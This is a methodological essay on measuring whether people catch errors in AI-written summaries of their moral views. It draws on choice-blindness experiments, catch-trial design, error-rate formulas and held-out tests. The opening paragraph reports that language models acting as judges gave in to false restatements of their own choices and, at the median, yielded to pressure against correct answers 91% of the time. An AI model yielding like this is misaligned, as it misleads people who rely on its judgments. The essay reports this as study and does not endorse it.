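Wu also tested whether language models could replace human judges. Fifteen models compared pairs of responses, and the experimenter then calmly told them they had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. But the models could reread their earlier answer and reasons. When they had given a choice without reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of them, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%. Thirteen models also faced open pressure to reconsider a correctly reported choice, and the median model gave way 91% of the time. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. Because the models could look up their answers in the transcript, these results can't be used to estimate how often a person would notice a wrong restatement.

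People can miss most swaps even when they always have a button for reporting them. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the study plan before the results were known. In the first experiment, 77 students chose between two faces 15 times. After each choice, the software showed them the chosen face again, and they clicked one of seven buttons to justify the choice. Six buttons named features such as the eyes, and the seventh was labelled "I chose the other card". On trials 7, 10 and 14, the software showed the other face instead. The students caught only about one in five of these swaps.

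Participants caught more alterations after losing some of their trust in the experimenter. Between trials 8 and 9, a fake error message sent two of the three groups out to ask for help. An actor playing a researcher fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he was not really up to the task.

| Altered trial | Competent researcher | Incompetent researcher | No error message |
|---|---|---|---|
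| 7 (before the message) | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| 10 | 11% | 44% | 13% |
| 14 | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The groups had only 24 to 27 members, so 44% is 12 people. But two further experiments had similar results. When an actor in the waiting room spoke badly of the laboratory, students detected 25% of swaps on trial 7, compared with 0% when he praised it. The difference had disappeared by trial 14. In an online experiment with 442 people, a welcome message suggesting that the researchers were inexperienced also raised detection, but only on the first altered trial. Objections to accurate trials stayed below 5% throughout.

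Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it passes a threshold, and that distrust lowers the threshold. A lower threshold alone would increase false alarms along with hits. If such signals follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, a threshold low enough to raise hits from 13% to 44% would also have raised false alarms from 2.5% to about 17%. In the first experiment, false alarms were only 2.2%, so the students who had met the incompetent researcher seem to have checked the faces more carefully, as well as being more willing to complain. In the other two experiments, false alarms rose slightly, from 0.4% to 2.9% and from 2.4% to 3.9%.

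A general warning has less effect. In the line-up study, Sagana and colleagues told some witnesses beforehand that "procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification procedures". These witnesses immediately reported more of the changes than those who were warned only later, but the difference between them and witnesses who were never warned could have been due to chance. By the end of the session, after everyone had answered direct questions about possible changes, the witnesses warned beforehand had detected no more changes than the others.

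The form of the question also affects f. The online Argentine experiment asked people outright whether they would like to change their answer, and they said yes for about 7% of the unaltered answers. The planted statements should therefore come with the same question, buttons and instructions as the real summary. If Anna sees "Is this your view?" under her summary and "Please check this for mistakes" under the planted statements, h will reflect more careful reading than she gave the summary.

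The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as an objection, because few people say that someone else has changed their answer. In the tablet study, people said they had misread something for 37% of their corrections, blamed the equipment for 34%, and said they had changed their mind for the remaining 29%. All three explanations should count as hits. The new marks were within about nine points of the original ones on average, on a 100-point scale, so most of these people evidently knew what they thought.

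### How many alterations, and where

Planting more alterations per person takes little effort, but it adds less information than it seems to. In the American online study, people corrected 41% of alterations. If each correction had been independent, about 7% of participants would have corrected none of the five alterations and about 1% all of them. The actual figures were 38% and 18%. Because some people check every statement and others check none, a second alteration mostly gives the same information about a person as the first.

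If ρ is the correlation between one person's responses to different alterations, then m alterations give as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. The margin of error that Strandberg and colleagues report for their average implies a ρ of roughly 0.6, so five alterations per person are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. In the tablet study, where an experimenter sat with each participant, ρ was only about 0.15, so three alterations were equivalent to more than two. Online studies should therefore spend their money on more people rather than more alterations per person.

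Later alterations also measure something different from the first. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces and explain ten of their choices, five of which the software had swapped. Participants caught 17% of the swaps, but only two caught the first one. The more swaps a person had already caught, the more likely they were to catch the next. This is partly because attentive people catch more swaps throughout, but the first catch probably also puts people on their guard. Even so, seven of the 12 people who caught a swap missed a later one. Hit rates also rose in Sagana and colleagues' face-rating study, from 35% for the first alteration to 40% and 47% for the next two.

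The first alteration a person meets therefore gives the best estimate of how carefully people read when nothing has alerted them, and it should be analysed separately. Its position should vary at random so that the estimate does not depend on a particular statement or on how tired people are. Anna should also see her real summary before any altered statements. If she caught an alteration first, she might read the summary more suspiciously than usual, and her "yes" would no longer be comparable with other people's.

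After that, she might see eight more statements, six accurate and two altered (one drastically, one slightly). The accurate ones hide the altered ones and are used to estimate f. Many are needed because false alarms are rare. Taya and colleagues found none in 160 accurate trials, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. The safest accurate statements are verdicts that Anna gave twice. If she objects to an "accurate" principle, she may have found a real fault in it, so the researcher should not automatically record a false alarm.

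Researchers running a large study can show each person only one summary and choose at random who gets an altered one, so that nobody learns to expect alterations. About 100 people with altered summaries would be enough to estimate h to within ten percentage points either way. The responses to unaltered summaries would give an estimate of f.

Neither design is a good way to grade individuals, because a person who notices half of all alterations will still miss three in a row one time in eight. Two or three catch trials per person can be used to estimate how often a group notices alterations, but they can't show that Anna was careless.

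### Rare alterations

People searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts the original finding that misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) notes that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain a target. If people checking restatements show the same effect, a study in which a third of the statements are wrong will overestimate how well people catch a good model's occasional mistakes.

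Matching faces to identity photographs is closer to checking a restatement, because both involve comparing two things and deciding whether they agree. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when a tenth were. In *You shall not pass* (2020), an 80 to 20 split was enough to increase errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) cites two other studies in which rarity did not significantly affect performance. It also notes that people in several studies shifted towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

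The experiments on choice blindness do not settle whether alterations are harder to catch when they are rare. Half of the explained answers were altered both in Singapore, where people caught 17%, and in the Swedish tablet study, where they caught 58%, so other differences between the studies matter more than the proportion. Rarity may also work differently here. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10% or 50% of displays contained a target, and attributed the misses mainly to drifting attention. Anna reads only nine statements, so her attention has little time to drift. But she probably assumes from the start that a researcher will not show her somebody else's answers, and this assumption may have the same effect as extreme rarity. The incompetent researcher in Chile may have raised the hit rate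 by weakening this assumption.

A researcher can test for an effect of rarity by randomly assigning some participants to see one altered statement in ten and others one in three. The comparison would be fair only if it used the first alteration each person saw and that alteration came late in the sequence in both groups, but by then the one-in-three group would already have seen others. It is simpler to keep the proportion low for everyone and accept a less precise estimate.

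### Spoiled items, suspicion and extra vigilance

The reading itself costs little, perhaps four minutes for eight statements. A greater cost is that an alteration can change the view it was meant to test. In the Swedish election study, participants marked their voting intention again at the end, on a 100 mm line running from one coalition to the other. People with altered answers had moved 15.9 mm towards the false score on average, and controls had moved 1.7 mm towards their true one. One in ten switched from one side to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided. (Hall and colleagues say that 48% were willing to consider a switch, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after.)

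The Argentine experiments did not reproduce this result. None of the people interviewed in Buenos Aires switched candidates. Online, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People told Rieznik and colleagues that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party, or that the questions had not covered what mattered to them. Altered marks also did not change people's overall opinions of the candidates in the American studies.

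Party loyalty may explain some of the resistance. About half of the Swedes who were not influenced said they had ignored the false score because of their ideology or past votes. Anna has no such loyalty to guide her views on secrets, so an altered principle may affect her more. In the Singapore study, people's preferences between faces shifted towards the swapped choice on the same day, but the effect had disappeared about two weeks later. The researcher should treat any view that an alteration touches as unusable, and plant alterations only in cases that the rest of the study can do without.

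Alterations can also unsettle people who do not object. In the line-up study, witnesses' average confidence fell from 69% to 44% after they saw a face they had not picked, but only from 71% to 66% after they saw an accurate result. Some people may quit instead. In the online Argentine experiment, 33% of people with altered answers did not finish, compared with 27% of controls. If the extra dropouts quit because they had noticed something odd, the hit rate among those who finished is too low.

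Open suspicion is rare. Only one of the 113 Swedes with altered answers thought the experimenter had tampered with them, and none of the New Yorkers did. But if Anna catches an alteration, she may conclude that the model is careless and start rejecting accurate statements too. Participants may also warn each other, which is why Rieznik and colleagues asked theirs not to "spoil" the experiment. And the researcher will have to tell everyone about the deception afterwards.

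People who have caught an alteration become more vigilant. Their later endorsements may deserve more trust, but they no longer show how people would respond to the same procedure without catch trials. To measure the difference, the researcher can omit the alterations for a random part of the sample, then show everyone an accurate statement and an altered one at the end. If those who saw the earlier alterations object to both statements more often than the others do, they have become readier to complain. If they object more often only to the altered one, they are reading more carefully.

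## What a missed alteration means and how many endorsements are wrong

Anna has twice answered that someone "may tell" a bus company about a driver's blackouts. The researcher now shows her the same case with the answer changed to "must keep quiet", and she agrees that this is her view. The researcher records a missed alteration, but Anna could have agreed for any of four reasons.

As with her "yes" to the summary, she may have overlooked the mistake, noticed it and kept quiet (covert detection), or changed her mind on reading the new answer. She may also be indifferent, with a preference so slight that either answer seems acceptable. A summary that gives her a firm rule will then overstate what she believes. The remedy depends on the reason, since making it easier to object could bring out covert detections but would not help someone who had noticed nothing.

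### People who notice and say nothing

Most experiments on choice blindness treat people's silence about an alteration as a failure to notice it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by asking people afterwards which items had changed and by measuring their pupils, which widen in surprise.

In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and guessed which in each pair had scored higher in a photography competition. On eight trials, the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected, left it on the screen for five seconds and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Nobody had told them to look out for errors. At the end, the researchers explained the swaps, handed out a sheet with all the pairs and asked people to mark the ones that had been swapped.

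People objected at once to 56.4% of the swaps but later marked 84.5% on the sheet. They marked 83% of the swaps they had let pass and only 3% of the pairs the computer had left unchanged. The ten people who never objected during the experiment later marked an average of 6.7 of the eight swaps, about as many as everyone else. The gap was especially wide for the first swap. Of the 41 people, 10 objected to it during the experiment and 31 marked it later.

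Nine of the ten silent people said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Those who objected to some swaps and let others pass usually explained that they thought they had pressed the wrong key. One participant was visibly startled by the first two swaps, said something like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for the choice anyway. Eight of the ten silent people said they had also explained pictures they knew they had not picked, so a fluent explanation doesn't prove that someone missed the swap.

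The pupil measurements support the same conclusion. On average, people's pupils were wider after a swap than after an accurate picture, whether or not they objected. Using pupil size alone, Grassi and colleagues could tell swapped from accurate pictures 65.5% of the time, compared with about half the time by guessing. But they could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones.

If covert detection explains this, people's pupils should stay narrow when they really notice nothing. The best candidates for such cases are swaps that people neither reported nor marked later. Only 16 of these trials, from 11 people, had usable pupil data, which is too few to settle the matter. The average widening was less than half of that for reported swaps, and the margin of error ran from slightly below zero to nearly the full effect.

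The second experiment used black-and-white photographs of faces, as the early studies of choice blindness did, and its results were less clear. The 23 participants objected at once to 59.8% of the swaps but marked only 43.5% on the sheet afterwards. They failed to mark almost half of the swaps they had objected to, so their marks depended on their memory for strangers' faces as much as on what they had noticed. This time, pupils also widened on swaps that people neither reported nor marked. Either people noticed these swaps and forgot them, or pupils respond to mismatches that people are never aware of.

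A rough correction for forgetting is possible if we assume that people remember a swap they noticed silently as often as one they objected to, and that they mark a swap they never noticed as often as they mark an accurate pair. They would then have noticed about 47% of the face swaps they let pass and about 96% of the photograph swaps. Objecting aloud probably helps people remember a swap, in which case 47% is too low. Grassi and colleagues, who don't correct for forgetting, estimate that people noticed 65.5% of all unreported swaps in the two experiments.

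These figures may also be too high. Someone who noticed nothing at the time could see the two photographs side by side on the sheet, remember that she chose the lake but explained the bridge, and work out the answer. Grassi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their best evidence against it is that 30 of the 41 people mentioned the changes before hearing about the trick, when asked only whether anything about the experiment had been special. Those 30 included several of the ten who had never objected.

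Some people who said nothing about a swap seem to have noticed it and let it go because they had no strong preference. The more confident people were in a choice, the more likely they were to report a swap at the time, but confidence made much less difference to whether they identified it later. One participant who said nothing about a swap but later identified it had remarked, "The pictures were very similar. It was a 50:50 decision."

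The experiments show that covert detection happens and can be common, but not how common it is when people read statements of their moral views. Participants guessing which photograph won more votes had little reason to object to a swap, because the guess didn't commit them to anything. Anna has more reason to object if a researcher misstates her view on secrets, but her summary is new to her, so a mistake in it may be harder to notice than a swapped photograph.

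### Evidence that many misses are genuine

The Lund University researchers who discovered choice blindness have long argued that most people who don't report an alteration haven't noticed it. For moral statements, their main evidence is how surprised people seemed when they learned of the reversals. Hall and colleagues add that the debriefing gave people an incentive to exaggerate what they had noticed, because claiming a suspicion is less embarrassing than admitting they had argued against their own view. Even so, people claimed a suspicion about only a small minority of the reversals they had let pass. If they had silently noticed most of them, we would expect many more such claims. However, the Swedish participants were asked to point out a statement only after they had volunteered a suspicion, which is a less sensitive test than marking a sheet.

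A more direct approach is to remove people's reasons for staying silent. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) reports an online experiment in which 200 people chose between faces. Half knew that some of the faces shown back to them as their choices would be wrong, and had instructions to catch these. They missed 24% of the swaps, compared with 58% in the other half. People told to catch errors have no obvious motive for hiding them, so about a quarter of the swaps in that group seem to have gone unnoticed. The 34-point difference may reflect silence in the other half, or people may look harder when they expect mistakes.

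*Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Vogel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report of this work, suggests that people accept a wrong outcome when their trust in the feedback outweighs the signs of a mismatch. If so, there may be no sharp line between noticing and not noticing. Anna could find "must keep quiet" odd but assume that the researcher's records are better than her memory, and conclude that she must have said it.

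The two groups of researchers even disagree about what a Lund eye-tracking study found. Vogel cites it as showing very little difference in pupil size between unreported swaps and accurate trials. Grassi and colleagues cite it as showing that pupils widened on both reported and unreported swaps, though more on the reported ones.

*Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) took another route. If people keep quiet out of politeness or deference, those who are less susceptible to social pressure should object more often, and some research suggests that autistic people are less susceptible. The experiment gave autistic and non-autistic adults 25 choices between faces and swapped five. The groups did not differ significantly in how many swaps they caught, and neither caught more than two on average. (The abstract counts 16 autistic and 21 non-autistic participants and the methods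 section 18 and 32. The reported statistics fit the larger numbers.)

This is only weak evidence against covert detection. The groups were small, and both caught so few swaps that a difference between them would be hard to see. The researchers had also shown everyone a box labelled "I did not intend to choose this face" and explained that it was there in case they misclicked, so objecting took little courage. Most of the people who stayed silent in the photograph experiment said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the task, which has nothing to do with politeness, and an autistic participant might well think the same.

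Even when people don't correct an altered answer, lower confidence in it can be a sign that they registered the error. In the online Argentine experiment, Rieznik and colleagues showed people four of their political answers, two of them altered, and asked how confident they were in each before asking whether they wanted to change it. Among people who changed neither altered answer, 60% were less confident in both of these than in either accurate one. If the alterations hadn't affected confidence, this would be expected of only one person in six.

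Part of the effect may arise because the altered answers always lay near the middle of the scale, and people may feel less sure of moderate positions. When Rieznik and colleagues compared undetected alterations only with accurate answers that were about equally moderate, average confidence was still lower for the alterations, at 74.2 out of 100 compared with 80.4. They call this "unconscious detection", but they classified people as unaware only because those people had declined to change the answer, so some may have known that something was wrong.

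Asking about confidence after every statement takes a few seconds and may pick up doubts that people don't voice. But a six-point gap is useful only for comparing groups and can't show whether Anna noticed anything.

Researchers also can't tell from people's explanations who noticed an alteration but didn't mention it. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) used word counts and a statistical analysis of meaning to compare 163 explanations of swapped faces with 228 explanations of genuine choices. It found very few differences. Raters in the original 2005 study also found the two kinds of explanation equally emotional, specific and certain.

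### Helping people to remember what they thought

Some people miss an alteration because they have not recalled their original judgment. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (*A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, 2013) repeated the Lund experiment with 30 students in France. They used the same faces and swapped three of the 15 choices. For two of the swaps, the experimenter showed the wrong face straight away and asked for reasons. For the third, the experimenter handed the picture back face down and began an interview.

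The interviewer asked the student to think back to the moment when the two faces appeared, then went through the choice step by step, asking what the student looked at first, what happened next, and how the student knew that they had decided. The interviewer never asked "why", because that question tends to make people produce justifications instead of memories. After 17 to 45 minutes, the student turned the picture over.

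Students detected 80% of the swaps that followed an interview and 33% of the others. These figures include detections that students reported only when questioned at the end. Immediate objections rose from 10% without an interview to 32% with one, so about two thirds of the students did not object on seeing the wrong face, even after half an hour of careful recollection. Many said later that they had noticed something, which fits well with covert detection.

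The interviewer knew which pictures had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this by saying that the interviewer never mentioned what the chosen face looked like, and that recordings confirm it. But tone of voice or spending half an hour on a single picture can also put someone on their guard. Petitmengin and colleagues also describe these interviews only for swapped faces, so we don't know how often interviewed students would have rejected a face they really had chosen.

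Most studies can't spend half an hour on each statement. A designer could try a shorter version, in which Anna recalls two or three of the cases she judged and what decided each one before she reads her summary. She should do the same before she reads the planted statements. Nobody has shown that this works as well as the full half hour.

### Recording objections and asking afterwards

The researcher needs rules for classifying what people say, preferably written before the study begins. These categories would separate open objections from the various signs of silent noticing:

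| Category | What Anna does | Counts as a hit? |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | Rejects or edits the statement, says she must have misread, or argues for her original answer | Yes |
| Hesitation | Expresses a vague doubt, but agrees | No |
| Unprompted recall | Mentions the change later, when asked whether anything seemed odd | No |
| Prompted recall | Picks the statement out of a list | No |
| No sign | Agrees and recalls nothing | No |

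Only an objection counts as a hit, because feedback elicitation would record every other response as an endorsement. Hall and colleagues' overall figures measure something different because they also include mistakes that people mentioned only in the debriefing, after they had approved the wrong statement. The other response categories help to explain the misses.

Two people who don't know which statements were altered should classify the responses independently. Two of the researchers agreed on 97% of the spoken explanations in the photograph experiment and 91% in the face experiment. They counted an explanation as an objection if it clearly described the picture the person had really chosen, even if the person did not complain. They put vague remarks in a separate category, which contained only 11 of the 512 swaps in the two experiments. If a study has many more vague responses than this,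 the researcher should calculate h twice, once counting them as hits and once as misses.

The questions about what people noticed should come at the end of the same session, after the last endorsement, because asking earlier would put people on guard for the remaining statements. If the questions came a week later, the answers would depend on memory, and the face experiment suggests that people can forget even their own objections within the hour.

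Hall and colleagues moved from general to specific questions, and the same order would suit Anna. The researcher first asks her whether anything seemed strange. Anna then judges the altered cases again without seeing either version of her answer. The researcher waits until after this step to tell her that some of the statements may have been wrong and to give her a list to mark, in which accurate statements outnumber altered ones. The rate at which people mark accurate statements shows how much of their success at finding altered ones is guesswork.

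The new verdict and the list together help to separate the explanations of a miss. Suppose Anna let "must keep quiet" pass in the case of the bus driver:

- If she now answers "may tell" and marks the statement as wrong, she probably noticed the change and kept quiet.
- If she answers "may tell" and does not mark it, she probably overlooked it.
- If she answers "must keep quiet" and marks it, she seems to have changed her mind knowingly.
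- If she answers "must keep quiet" and does not mark it, the alteration may have changed her view without her noticing, or she may simply have given one of her occasional stray answers.

Indifference can produce any of these patterns, so the researcher should also ask the participant how much she cares which answer stands. For each statement she marks, the researcher can also ask why she said nothing at the time. The options should include that she took the error for her own slip, a software fault or part of the study, that she was reluctant to complain, that she didn't mind, and that she came to agree with the statement. She can report only what she remembers and is willing to admit, but her answers can show where the procedure needs repair. If most people thought the errors were part of the study, clearer instructions may solve the problem. If most were reluctant to complain, letting them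 edit the text privately may help.

### How many endorsed summaries are wrong

A researcher can use h and f to estimate how far to trust a "yes". A summary counts as wrong if it misstates the view behind a person's verdicts, and q is the share of all summaries that are wrong. The researcher has to decide how serious a misstatement must be to count, for example one that conflicts with at least two verdicts that the person gave twice.

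Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries for 1,000 people, and 100 of them are wrong (q = 0.10). People object to half of the wrong summaries (h = 0.50) and to 3% of the right ones (f = 0.03). They therefore endorse 50 wrong summaries and 873 right ones. Of these 923 endorsements, 50 are wrong, or 5.4%. In general:

share of endorsed summaries that are wrong = q(1 − h) / [q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

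Wu found a hit rate of 9% when people compared AI responses. If people catch wrong summaries at the same rate, they endorse 91 of the 100 wrong ones, and 9.4% of all endorsements are wrong. Since 10% of the summaries were wrong to begin with, asking for agreement barely lowers the error rate. The table gives the results for other hit rates, with q and f unchanged.

| Hit rate (h) | Wrong summaries endorsed, out of 100 | Endorsements that are wrong | Objections that are justified |
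|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 91 | 9.4% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 75 | 7.9% | 48% |
| 0.50 | 50 | 5.4% | 65% |
| 0.80 | 20 | 2.2% | 75% |

The last column matters if the model rewrites a summary whenever somebody objects. With a hit rate of 0.09, three out of four objections are to accurate summaries, so most rewrites would change text that was already right.

Rewriting rejected summaries does not necessarily reduce the share of endorsed summaries that are wrong. If each new version is as likely to be wrong as the first, and people read it with the same care, that share stays at 5.4% however many rounds it takes to reach a "yes". It falls only if the model uses the objection to write a more accurate version, or if people read more carefully after finding a mistake.

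Covert detection doesn't change these figures. If Anna notices that her summary is wrong and approves it anyway, the researcher still has a wrong summary that she has endorsed. But if the summary has changed her mind, the researcher must decide whether the study is meant to find her earlier view or her present one.

The formula also assumes that careful and careless readers are equally likely to receive a wrong summary. But people who rush through the cases may give erratic verdicts, which lead to worse summaries, and may then rush through the summary too. Suppose half the participants are careful, with 5% of their summaries wrong and a hit rate of 0.80, while the other half are careless, with 15% wrong and a hit rate of 0.20. The averages are still q = 0.10 and h = 0.50, but 6.9% of the endorsements are now wrong instead of 5.4%.

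### Estimating the error rate from objections

In practice, nobody knows q in advance. The researcher knows only the objection rate, r, which is the share of people who object to their real summary. Some of them object to a wrong summary and some to a right one, so:

r = qh + (1 − q)f

Solving this for q gives:

q = (r − f) / (h − f)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here an objection corresponds to a positive test result. If 7.7% of people object to their summaries, with h = 0.50 and f = 0.03, then q = 0.047/0.47 = 0.10, meaning that 10% of the summaries are wrong.

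The estimate becomes less precise as the gap between h and f shrinks. With a gap of 0.47, an error of one percentage point in r shifts q by about 2 points. With h = 0.09, the gap is only 0.06, and the same error shifts q by about 17 points. An objection rate of 3.6% would then mean that 10% of summaries are wrong, 4.6% would mean 27%, and 2.6% would give a negative number. Random variation alone easily moves r by a point in a sample of a few hundred people. When h is this low, researchers can't estimate the error rate from objections and should find a way to make people read more carefully.

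Errors in f distort the estimate of q almost as much. With h = 0.50 and r = 7.7%, raising f from 3% to 5% lowers the estimate from 10% to 6%, and at 8% it falls below zero. Differences of this size are realistic, since f was below 4% in the experiments by Marchant and colleagues but about 7% in the online Argentine one. People may also object to accurate principles more often than to accurate verdicts, because they dislike a word or want to add a qualification. A false-alarm rate based only on verdicts would then be too low, and the formula would count objections about style as errors in the summaries.

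An error in the hit rate, h, matters less when few summaries are wrong. If the true hit rate were 0.40 instead of 0.50, q would be 12.7% instead of 10%. This holds only while h is well above f. If the measured hit rate is 0.09 but the true one is 0.06, correcting it doubles the estimate of q from 10% to 20%.

Careless readers distort this calculation too. In the example with careful and careless halves, only 6.2% of people would object, and the formula would give q = 6.8%, although 10% of the summaries were wrong. Estimating h and q separately for people with steady and erratic verdicts would reduce this error, but comparing the two groups' objection rates isn't enough by itself.

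### Are planted errors as noticeable as real ones?

Both formulas assume that people catch the model's own mistakes at the same rate as planted alterations. If real mistakes are harder to see, both results will be too low. Suppose people catch half of the planted errors but only a quarter of the real ones, and 10% of summaries are wrong. Then 5.2% of people object, and the researcher calculates that q is 4.7% and that 2.5% of endorsed summaries are wrong. In fact, 7.9% of endorsed summaries are wrong, about three times the estimate.

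Software engineers approach this problem with error seeding, a technique Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in the early 1970s. To estimate how many faults a program still contains, they plant known faults and have testers search for both planted and real ones. If the testers find 10 of 20 planted faults and 15 real ones, they have presumably found about half of the real faults, so about 15 should remain.

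This works only if planted and real faults are equally easy to find. Planted faults can mislead in either direction. In 2005 James Andrews, Lionel Briand and Yvan Labiche reported that software faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Faults made by small mechanical changes to the code, such as replacing one operator with another, behaved much more like real ones.

In feedback elicitation, planted errors are more likely to be too easy to notice, especially if they are reversals. The face experiment by Grassi and colleagues gives some support for this. The odds that people reported a swap were less than a third as high when the two faces had similar attractiveness ratings as when the ratings clearly differed. But the photograph experiment showed no clear effect of similarity.

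A researcher can therefore plant alterations of graded size, measured by how many of a person's 20 verdicts the altered summary contradicts. Some participants, chosen at random, would see a summary that contradicts two of their verdicts, others one that contradicts five, and others one that contradicts ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the hit rates are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.60. If 70% of the model's own errors contradict two verdicts, 20% contradict five and 10% contradict ten, the appropriate hit rate is the weighted average:

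0.70 × 0.15 + 0.20 × 0.35 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.235

The simple average of the three rates is 0.37, which would be much too high. To find out how large the model's errors are, the researcher has to check summaries against verdicts, including summaries that people accepted, because the ones people objected to will include too many of the conspicuous errors.

Two errors of the same size may still differ in how noticeable they are. To make planted errors more realistic, a researcher could alter the model's input instead of its output. For example, the researcher could reverse Anna's verdicts on the two deceived friends and have the model summarize the altered set. The summary would be as fluent as any other, and the error would take the form the model naturally gives it. If the model's real summary already leaves out the friends, as Anna's does, the researcher would have to change other verdicts.

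The researcher can also test the assumption directly after compiling a list of real summaries that contradict, say, two verdicts. Suppose 60 people received such a summary and nine of them objected. That 15% rate matches the hit rate for planted errors of that size in the example, so the planted errors would seem to be a fair substitute. If only three had objected, the rate would be 5%, barely above the false-alarm rate, and the hit rate for planted errors would be a poor guide to how well people catch real ones.

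## Comparing endorsed summaries with earlier case verdicts

A planted alteration tests whether Anna notices a wrong statement, while comparing her summary with her earlier case verdicts tests the summary itself and does not depend on her noticing errors. A judge (a person or a language model) works out which verdict the summary implies for each case, and the researcher counts how often it matches Anna's.

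### Holding some cases back

Anna's summary fits 18 of her 20 verdicts, but this doesn't show that it would predict 90% of her verdicts on new cases, because the model had all 20 when it wrote the summary. A list of the 20 verdicts would fit every one and still give no indication of what she thinks about a 21st case. A model can end up writing something close to such a list by adding an exception for each verdict that doesn't fit. With a response error (e) of 0.10, about two of the 20 verdicts are slips, so some of these exceptions would describe Anna's mistakes and make the summary worse at predicting her other verdicts.

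A misfit on these 20 cases is still worth knowing about, because it means the model left something out even with the verdict in view. A good fit means very little. To find out whether the summary is accurate, the researcher needs held-out cases:

1. Before any feedback, Anna judges 40 cases, and the researcher sets 20 of them aside at random.
2. The model writes a summary from the other 20 verdicts, and Anna endorses it.
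3. A judge who has seen none of her verdicts reads the summary and the 20 held-out cases, and predicts her answer to each.
4. The researcher calculates the share of correct predictions.

If Anna judged the held-out cases after reading the summary, she might apply it to them instead of judging each one independently, and it would look more accurate than it is. If the researcher rewrites the summary after seeing where it fails, the new version is partly based on the held-out cases, so only fresh cases can test it.

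Machine-learning researchers often make fuller use of limited data by rotating which part they hold out for testing. Here, they would have a model write five summaries, each from 32 of the 40 verdicts, and test each summary on the remaining eight. This would test the method of writing summaries, but not the particular sentence Anna endorsed.

### Why self-agreement is not the ceiling

Suppose that, across a study, the judge correctly predicts 76% of held-out verdicts from people's own summaries. This figure means little by itself, because most people agree about many of the cases. So the researcher also has the judge predict each person's verdicts from another participant's summary, and the judge gets 64% right. When people judge the same cases again, they give the same verdict 82% of the time.

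It is tempting to treat 82% as the highest possible score, as if no summary could predict Anna better than she predicts herself. But when her first answer serves as a prediction of her second, a slip in either one spoils the match. A perfect account of her settled view contains no slips, so only a slip in the answer it has to predict can count against it. Disagreement of 18% corresponds to e = 0.10, so a perfect account would match 90% of single answers. People's own summaries could have beaten other people's by 26 points, and they did so by 12:

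(76 − 64) / (90 − 64) = 12/26 = 46%

With 82% as the ceiling, the result would have been 12/18, or 67%. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) illustrate the point in *Item-Mean Surrogates* with data from 2,057 people who answered the same survey questions twice, about four weeks apart. They estimated the stable part of how each person differed from others on particular questions. People's own earlier answers recovered only 58% of it, because those answers also contained noise.

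Some researchers report accuracy as a percentage of self-agreement, which also hides the baseline. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes simulated respondents that were 71.7% accurate as reaching about 87.7% of the human benchmark. On that scale, people's own summaries in the example would score 93%, but other people's summaries would still score 78%.

The error rate also helps separate people's slips from errors in the summaries. Let a be the share of settled views that the summaries get right. A prediction matches an answer if the summary is right and the person did not slip, or if the summary is wrong and the person slipped. So 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.76, which gives a = 0.825. Of the 24% of verdicts that the judge mispredicts, about 8 percentage points come from people's slips and about 16 from views that the summaries get wrong.

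This depends on a good estimate of e. If people remember their first answers, they will agree with themselves too often and the ceiling will be too high. Scoring only verdicts that people gave twice would raise the ceiling to about 99%, but it would leave out many of the close cases, which matter most.

The most common answer to each case is another useful baseline. In four datasets, Ahn and colleagues found that predicting the average answer for everyone beat a language model's individual predictions by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The model's predictions still reflected some individual differences. In one dataset, they explained 4.4% of the variation in people's departures from the average, but almost none when the researchers assigned them to the wrong people.

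Comparing people's own summaries with another person's can detect this kind of personal information, and comparing them with the most common answer shows whether there is enough of it to be useful. If the most common answer were right 70% of the time in the example, people's own summaries would close only 6 of the remaining 20 points. Researchers seldom make the second comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used such predictions. Only six checked them against individuals' answers to several questions, and none of those six reported the average answer as a baseline.

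### What held-out tests have found

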